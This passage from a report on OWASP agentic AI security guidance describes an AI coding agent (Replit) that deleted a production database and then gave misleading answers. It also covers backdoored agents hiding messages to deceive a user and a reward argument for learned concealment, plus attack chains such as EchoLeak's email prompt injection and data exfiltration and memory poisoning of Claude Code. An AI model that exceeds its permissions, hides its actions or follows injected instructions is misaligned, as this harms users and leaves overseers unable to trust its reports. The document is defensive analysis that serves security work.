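Some of the named incidents also did little harm. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into an update of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon published the update without noticing, and it reached thousands of developers, but the instruction failed to run as intended. The AutoGPT case was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security. The incidents show that the attacks are possible, but the group picked them as examples, so they can't show how often such attacks happen or which entry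 should rank first. The 2026 LLM list, by contrast, drew partly on an incident count.

### How poisoning moved from training data to memory

Three of the OWASP documents cover poisoning, each in a different form. The 2025 LLM list has data and model poisoning (LLM04), and *Threats and Mitigations* has memory poisoning (T1). To poison an agent's memory, an attacker doesn't need access to training data and may only have to talk to the agent or leave text where it will read it. *Threats and Mitigations* left poisoned document searches to the LLM list. ASI06 covers both memory and the documents an agent searches, along with anything else the application gives the model as input.

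At NIST, Sotiropoulos attributed this shift to companies increasingly adapting agents by giving them memories instead of retraining the model. As a result, he said, risks that used to arise in "controlled training pipelines" now arise while the agent is running. This makes many of the pipeline checks in his book less useful, because they inspect a model before release and an agent can store false memories afterwards.

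OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case that researchers at Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a project from the internet and asked the agent for help. The agent offered to install some missing software packages, and the developer agreed. The installation planted instructions in the agent's permanent memory and in its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as it works. The instructions also affected other projects and survived a restart.

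Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, where the model had given them special weight. That closed the route Cisco had found, but any agent that reads its memory can still act on a poisoned memory. The account comes from a co-lead of the ASI06 entry who took part in the Cisco research, so it illustrates the entry well but does not independently support it.

### EchoLeak

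EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account. The flaw let an outsider steal confidential data by sending one email, and the victim didn't have to open it or click on anything.

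Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match the steps to possible defenses:

1. The email arrives with instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. A filter for injected instructions should act here. Microsoft had one, and it missed the email.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. Keeping outside mail apart from internal material would break the attack at this point.
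3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. A check on outgoing links should remove the address. Microsoft's check had a gap.
4. The employee's software loads the address automatically and the data leaks, as in OWASP's web page example. A list of approved sites should block this, but Aim found a way around Microsoft's list.

Microsoft had a control at three of the four steps, and all three failed. It lacked the separation in step 2, which would limit what the assistant can do, because an assistant that ignores outside mail can't summarise a customer's complaint. Labelling the mail as untrusted restricts the assistant less, but it works only if the model acts on the label.

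Copilot used only the victim's permissions, so checking the user's permissions would have changed nothing. Ravia calls the flaw a "scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to data that the text's sender could not have read. This is close to a confused deputy, except that the email's sender takes the place of the user.

Sotiropoulos drew a similar lesson at NIST, that zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) "still matters but alone is not enough". He recommended least privilege designed for agents, content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. Monitoring would probably have detected the leak only after step 4. In his simplified version of EchoLeak, Copilot sends out old emails and attachments, but Reddy and Gujral point out that the real Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Removing a "send" function, which works well against excessive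 agency, would therefore not have stopped the real attack.

Aim's advice on settings is inconsistent. Ravia wrote that, as far as he knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says customers can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added the option afterwards, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches introduced something similar.

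Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none", and Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) recorded another Copilot flaw that let outsiders obtain information through injected instructions. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

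### The exposure scale

In his NIST talk, Sotiropoulos set out a scale of eight kinds of agent and identified which of the ten risks deserve most attention for each. A company with one office assistant, for example, doesn't face all ten equally.

| Kind of agent | His example | Risk complexity | Entries to focus on (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's self-contained assistant | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Low | 01, 06, 09 |
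| Agent built into business software | Salesforce Einstein | Low to medium | 01, 02, 03, 09 |
| AI coding tool | Cursor | Low to medium | 01, 02, 05, 09, 10 |
| Agent built by non-programmers | Power Automate flows | Medium to high | 01, 02, 03, 05, 09 |
| Single agent built in-house | Internal LangChain agent | Medium to high | 01, 02, 03, 05, 06, 09, 10 |
| Agent with outside tools | Agent using third-party MCP tools | High | 02, 03, 04, 07, 09 |
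| Internal multi-agent system | Coordinated specialist agents | High | 03, 06, 07, 08, 10 |
| Federated agents across organisations | A2A network | Critical | 03, 04, 07, 08, 10 |

The scale is probably the most practical part of the talk, because a team can use it to decide where to start, but it needs careful reading. Copilot gets the lowest rating even though EchoLeak exposed anything the assistant could retrieve. The rating makes sense as a measure of how many things can go wrong and how they interact, but a manager could easily mistake it for a measure of how bad a leak would be. The last three rows also omit goal hijack, although agents at those levels still read untrusted text. Sotiropoulos presumably meant those rows to add to the earlier ones. He offered no incident data for the ratings, so they are his professional judgement.

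### Who uses the guidance

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) refer to or include *Threats and Mitigations*, that NVIDIA draws heavily on the group's threat modelling guide, and that GoDaddy has put the group's proposal for naming agents into production. They were promoting their own work, so the companies' own statements are better evidence of adoption.

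Microsoft explains all ten entries in the OWASP list and matches them to controls in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. For example, an agent there can't change its own logic unless somebody republishes it, which Microsoft presents as a defense against rogue agents. Microsoft isn't independent, though, because two members of its AI Red Team sat on the list's review board and it sells the controls. There is less evidence that AWS uses the list. In OWASP's press release, Matt Saner of AWS, who was also on the review board, called the company "pleased to be a contributor" and praised such frameworks, but he didn't say that AWS products use the list.

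The AI governance framework from FINOS, a financial industry group, has a page called *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The page refers to six of the ten entries in OWASP's list and leaves out tool misuse and privilege abuse, which seem important for banks. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, is marketing material built around the list.

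This shows that the list has given companies a common vocabulary, one of its aims. But neither the launch post nor Microsoft's page reports a test of whether the recommended controls work, which would require attacking similar agents with and without the controls and comparing the results.

### Securing Agentic Applications V2

The group's advice for people building agents is in a separate guide, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (July 2025), which was meant to give technical recommendations for designing, developing and deploying agents. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* followed on 10 November 2026. OWASP's description of the new edition puts much more emphasis on what happens after deployment, with runtime protection and assurance testing alongside identity controls and supply chain security. It also covers both single agents and multi-agent systems. This change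 of emphasis suits the problem of memory poisoning, which can begin long after a team has approved a release.

It is unconfirmed whether Sotiropoulos worked on V2. OWASP's page for it names no authors, and co-leading the Agentic Security Initiative doesn't establish that he wrote or edited any of it.

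## Standards, AI safety and the control of running agents, 2025 to 2026

Sotiropoulos wrote one piece of official guidance under his own name, a guide to implementing Britain's voluntary code for securing AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the code and the guide on 31 January 2025. DSIT (2025) said at the launch that it had developed the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and outside groups. It commissioned the guide because organisations had asked for more help with implementation, according to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), and DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes Sotiropoulos as having led the guide, so others may have contributed, but DSIT credits only him.

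### The British code

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | One thing the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | Giving the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs |
| Secure development | 5 | Recording where public training data came from |
| Secure deployment | 1 | Communicating with users and other affected people |
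| Secure maintenance | 2 | Monitoring the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 1 | Disposing properly of data and models |

In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but an organisation that wants to follow it must meet the requirements. Recording the origin of public training data is a requirement, whereas building in the means for human oversight is only a recommendation.

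Under the code's rule on training data, DSIT wants developers to keep the web address and date of each item, because it expects them to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. These records would let a developer check whether a page later reported as poisoned was in the training set, but they wouldn't have stopped anyone from planting the 250 documents in the poisoning study described earlier.

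Nine of the 13 principles belong to design and development, and only one is mainly about monitoring the running system. Some principles also apply in other phases, but the balance is close to that of Sotiropoulos's book, which emphasizes secure design and checks before release.

### His implementation guide

In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos identifies the threat that each provision addresses and suggests measures for it in four scenarios. His advice on whether to build a system at all differs by scenario.

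| Scenario | Example | What to consider before building |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that uses another company's model | A hospital chatbot that books appointments | Would a simpler program for that one task do? |
| Fraud detection | A mid-size software company that adapts an open-access model | Would a simpler model make decisions easier to explain? |
| LLM provider | A tech company selling access to a model for text, audio and images | Does the business need all those capabilities? |
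| Open-access LLM | A small organisation developing a model for legal work | Fine-tuning may expose data to a supplier, while building from scratch is complex |

The advice also varies with an organisation's size. Large organisations with a chatbot should review their security training material at least once a year. Small ones can keep a log of important developments, such as a new OWASP list, and discuss them at staff sessions. They can also teach secure coding through code reviews and mentoring instead of formal courses. Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" by risk, so it can mean continuously for one system and annually for another. This flexibility helps a firm with two developers, but it also lets a careless company choose the least demanding interpretation.

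In places, the guide does little to tailor its advice to each scenario. For role-specific training, the entries for three of the four scenarios just refer the reader back to the chatbot scenario. None of the scenarios involves an agent, although the guide's glossary defines agentic systems. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos told his NIST audience that an addendum on agents was in progress.

### Which document became which standard

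DSIT submitted both documents to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as standards organisations. ETSI handled them separately.

| British document | ETSI version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | TS 104 223 (April 2025), which became EN 304 223 (adopted 8 December 2025) | European Standard |
| Implementation guide | TR 104 128 (May 2025) | Technical report, for guidance only |

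ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles across the five phases. National standards bodies from over 30 European countries then took part in the consultation that turned it into a full European Standard (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The guide was not upgraded. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), lists the guide among documents that may be useful but "are not required for conformance".

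ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps most of Sotiropoulos's text, including the four scenarios, though the editors replaced some references to British agencies with "national guidelines". ETSI credits its technical committee on securing AI, on which he now sits.

His biographies are unclear about this history. His OWASP biography says he wrote the implementation guide to the code, "now the ETSI EN 304 223 standard", which could easily be misread as saying that his guide became the standard. His NIST slides call the guide "part of" the standard. More accurately, he wrote the guide that accompanies it.

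Neither ETSI document is law, so a company has to comply only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. The deadline of 30 September 2026 for adopting or endorsing EN 304 223 and withdrawing any conflicting standard applied to national standards bodies, not companies. ETSI says the standard supports the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act, and Sotiropoulos's slides call it "harmonised" with the Act. Under EU law, once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, so his wording could lead a company to expect legal protection that it doesn't have.

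### Security as a foundation for safety

In his book, Sotiropoulos treated security as one part of trustworthy AI. He went further in the government guide, writing that "AI Security underpins all aspects of AI Safety" and "safeguards Responsible AI". ETSI kept the first claim but softened the second, writing that security "is linked to" the responsible management of AI.

He has a good argument for part of this. An attacker who can change a model or its instructions can remove its safeguards, so safety measures need security to protect them. But "all aspects" goes too far, because a hospital chatbot can give dangerous advice without being attacked, and securing the server won't improve that advice.

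Sotiropoulos also represented OWASP in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which worked with NIST. His slides list the role but don't describe what he did there, so his views on safety are easier to judge from the work on agents.

The OWASP agent documents cover harmful behaviour that needs no attacker. Misaligned behaviour is threat T7 in *Threats and Mitigations*, and rogue agents are the last entry in the agent top ten. In his slides, Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift" as ways an agent can go rogue. He advises companies to treat an agent's odd behaviour as they would an insider threat, meaning an employee who may be abusing legitimate access. This lets staff suspend the agent or cut its access before they know whether an attacker or a flaw in training caused the problem. Suspending the agent doesn't correct a training flaw, so the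 flaw will still be there when they switch the agent back on.

### Replit and the "Terminator movie"

His example of a rogue agent is a coding agent from Replit. In his account, the agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting what it had done.

The deletion is a case of excessive agency whatever the agent's reasons were. If the agent had lacked permission to delete live data, the invented task would have failed. The misleading answers are harder to deal with because they affect the people who are supposed to notice when something goes wrong.

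Sotiropoulos writes on his next slide that deceptive behaviour is "not a Terminator movie" and appears to attribute it to over-optimisation, in which training rewards a measurable target so strongly that a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. He supports the point with an OpenAI paper that, by his summary, shows that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse.

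Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so training on this test favours guessing. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

This explains confident mistakes well, but concealment less completely. An agent whose training rewarded reports of success might learn to report success after a failure, without any hostile intent. That is plausible, but the Replit story alone can't confirm it, because an agent that had lost track of what it had done could behave the same way.

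*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025), which lists Sotiropoulos among its contributors, gives a more worrying picture of deception. It describes two agents with hidden backdoors that share a message board with a human user. The agents hide messages in harmless-looking posts and use them to coordinate in deceiving the user. Somebody has tampered with these agents, so the example doesn't refute Sotiropoulos's account of deception without an attacker, but it does show that over-optimisation is only one possible source of deception.

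The "Terminator" line is reassuring only about motive, because deception would be just as dangerous if its origin were innocent. A company that relies on an agent's own reports has the same problem whether the agent is malicious or has learned that reporting good news earns a higher score. In either case, the sensible response is to check what happened in the database or the payment system.

### From secure design to runtime control

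By June 2026, Sotiropoulos was putting much more weight on runtime control, which means monitoring and limiting a system while it runs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he argued that defenders must shift their focus from governing development to monitoring and controlling agents at machine speed. His January slides had already recommended monitoring agents for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and he hasn't withdrawn his earlier advice on design.

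His most direct reason is that agents can shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, so a review that takes a day may come long after the damage.

He also expects agents to become very cheap. He said OpenClaw and NanoClaw, which people can run on their own computers, had made agents accessible to almost anyone, and that the big model developers would soon turn them into a commodity. He compared this to how cheap drones changed warfare. Low prices weaken design reviews, because employees can install agents that nobody has submitted for review. They can also weaken runtime control, because a company can't easily monitor an agent on an employee's own laptop, although it can still limit what the employee's account can reach.

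The third reason is that agents may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. This argument relies heavily on the multi-agent paper discussed below.

### Approving each action or supervising

Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that groups of agents can overwhelm a human in the loop, a person who approves an action before the agent takes it. He said a swarm could require "a million responses at a time", which no human could give. He said defenders should plan for a human on the loop, where the agent acts by itself within automatic limits and a person watches and can step in.

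An imaginary customer service agent shows how supervision might work. When the agent proposes a refund, ordinary software checks the request before it reaches the payment system. The software allows refunds of up to £50, holds larger ones for a person to review, and records everything. An attacker who persuades the agent to issue 200 refunds of £50 would still get £10,000, since each refund is within the limit. A daily cap of £1,000 would stop the attack after 20 refunds. So the checks have to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones, and somebody has to think of the right cap in advance.

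Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* similarly says that the most damaging cases often involve actions the agent was technically allowed to take. It also distinguishes problems that people can investigate from those that need immediate intervention.

Sotiropoulos is right that having people approve every action doesn't scale. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, the checks take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A company with 100 such agents would need more than 200 full-time reviewers.

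The case for requiring human approval is much stronger for irreversible actions. If only 20 of those 2,000 actions can't be undone, a person could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. One hundred agents would still need about 13 reviewers, which is expensive but possible, and a company could reduce that number by allowing fewer agents to take irreversible actions. Speed also matters less for these actions. A security agent can disconnect a suspicious computer at once, because staff can reconnect it, but a person should decide whether to wipe it. Even reversible actions need limits, as the false alert in his cyber defense example showed.

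Requiring approval would have been a suitable safeguard for the deletion in the Replit incident, but it would not have helped with EchoLeak, where the irreversible step was a browser-style image request that no reviewer would have seen as an action. The list of actions needing approval also has to be kept in ordinary software, because an agent that misjudges a task may also misjudge whether the task is reversible.

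Sotiropoulos's own advice allows this compromise. His January slides still listed "per-action approval" among the key mitigations. The British code doesn't require a person to approve every action, but under it organisations that rely on human oversight must build technical measures that make the oversight work.

### How safe agents can form an unsafe system

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", which means that securing every part doesn't secure the whole system. For example, one agent might be able to read a company's confidential files but not contact anyone outside, while another can post on the web but not open the files. Each passes a security review by itself. But if the two can exchange messages, confidential material can reach the web without either agent exceeding its permissions.

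The paper traces such problems to several features of groups of agents. Agents may hold private information, small errors can spread through a network, and a shared workspace that helps agents cooperate also gives an attacker somewhere to interfere. Agents also communicate in free-form language, which lets them handle tasks nobody planned for but makes hidden messages possible. A company could leave less room for hidden messages by making its agents use fixed forms with a few permitted values, but the agents would be less useful.

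The argument supports Sotiropoulos's call to study agents as they interact, but it also raises a problem for runtime monitoring. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that harmful coordination may look identical to harmless conversation, even to someone who can read every message. If that is so, better logs won't be enough. For the two agents above, it is safer to block the route between them or check everything that leaves the company, and both measures can be planned before the system starts. Secure design therefore remains necessary for the problem that Sotiropoulos uses to argue for runtime control.

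The authors call their approach anticipatory and say the threats they study are "not yet widely observed in practice". The paper is therefore better evidence of which threats groups of agents make possible than of how often those threats occur.

Sotiropoulos is one of the paper's 24 authors and isn't among the seven listed as major contributors, so it would be wrong to treat the paper as a statement of his personal views. It first appeared in May 2025, and the version that names him dates from April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine presented it as a publication of the Agentic Security Initiative, but the project lead is Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford.

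### The research council and the risk tiers

The Agentic Security Initiative planned to announce an Agentic Research Council on 4 June 2026 at Infosecurity Europe, a trade conference in London. Sotiropoulos said the initiative had so far concentrated on security practitioners and now wanted researchers and practitioners to inform each other's work. The council's first topic is multi-agent security, and its plans include a public list of research topics, regular working groups and sponsorship for PhD students. It had not yet agreed on its charters when Sotiropoulos described it.

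Sotiropoulos wants research to reach practitioners faster than the usual standards process allows. The history of his own guide partly supports this. ETSI took less than a year to turn the British code into a European Standard, which seems quick for a standards body, but the addendum on agents was still unfinished when he spoke at NIST. In October 2026, ETSI held a conference session on the standard as a baseline "for addressing agentic AI" (ETSI, 2026). OWASP can publish sooner, although speed doesn't help much if nobody has tested the advice.

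OWASP also scheduled a report on the state of agentic AI and its governance for 1 June 2026. Sotiropoulos said it would match controls from the agent top ten to tiers of risk, from lightweight copilots to manufacturing systems built from many components. It would also explain how to turn those controls into monitoring, incident response and compliance work. The tiers resemble the exposure scale in his January talk, and companies could likewise misread them as a measure of how bad a leak would be.
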